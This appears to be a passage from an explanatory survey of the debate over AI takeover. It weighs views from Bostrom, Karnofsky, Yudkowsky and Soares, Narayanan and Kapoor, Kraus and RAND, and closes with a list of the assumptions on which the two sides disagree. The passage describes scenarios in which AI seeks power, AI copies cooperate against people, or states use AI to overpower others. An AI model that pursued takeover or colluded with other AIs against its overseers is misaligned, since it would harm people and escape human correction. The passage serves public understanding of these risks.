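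Matthew Barnett, cited by Mohseni, argues that an AI that no longer needed people would also have less reason to harm them. That depends on whether people are using something it wants. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the researcher Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

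The intent to take over could come from a person or a state instead of the AI. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that once AI is capable enough to take control, the danger exists whether the AI pursues its own goals or a bad actor directs it. Many of the weak links in the table at the start of this section would not hold back a government, which can sign contracts, own data centres and command an army. A government could therefore overpower others with an AI much weaker than the one Bostrom describes. AI could also replace some of the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has often limited what rulers can do.

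Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about superintelligence. They warn that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make this danger worse by concentrating power in companies and governments. Those who expect a hostile superintelligence can reply that spreading powerful AI widely gives more people the chance to build one.

### Assumptions on which the two sides disagree

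- **Self-improvement:** Bostrom and the AI Futures Project expect AI research to carry AI far beyond human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow feedback from the real world to hold it back.
- **Independence:** A takeover that kills most people requires AI and robots that can maintain power stations and make chips. One that leaves people working does not.
- **Unity among AIs:** Karnofsky assumes that the copies cooperate against people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that different AIs might do so. Kraus thinks many could remain on the human side.
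- **Undiscovered methods:** Pessimists expect a superintelligence to find weapons and strategies that nobody can now describe. Sceptics give little weight to methods without an example.
- **Speed in the physical world:** The less an AI has to wait for experiments, construction and deliveries, the less time people have to respond.
- **Goals:** Yudkowsky and Soares think today's training methods will produce goals that leave no place for people. Kraus thinks developers may be able to prevent this, partly by using AI to help.
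- **The human response:** Takeover stories usually assume that governments and companies react late. Sceptics expect earlier accidents and attacks to make them act sooner.
- **What counts as defeat:** RAND asked whether every human being would die. Karnofsky also counts a world in which people survive as captives.
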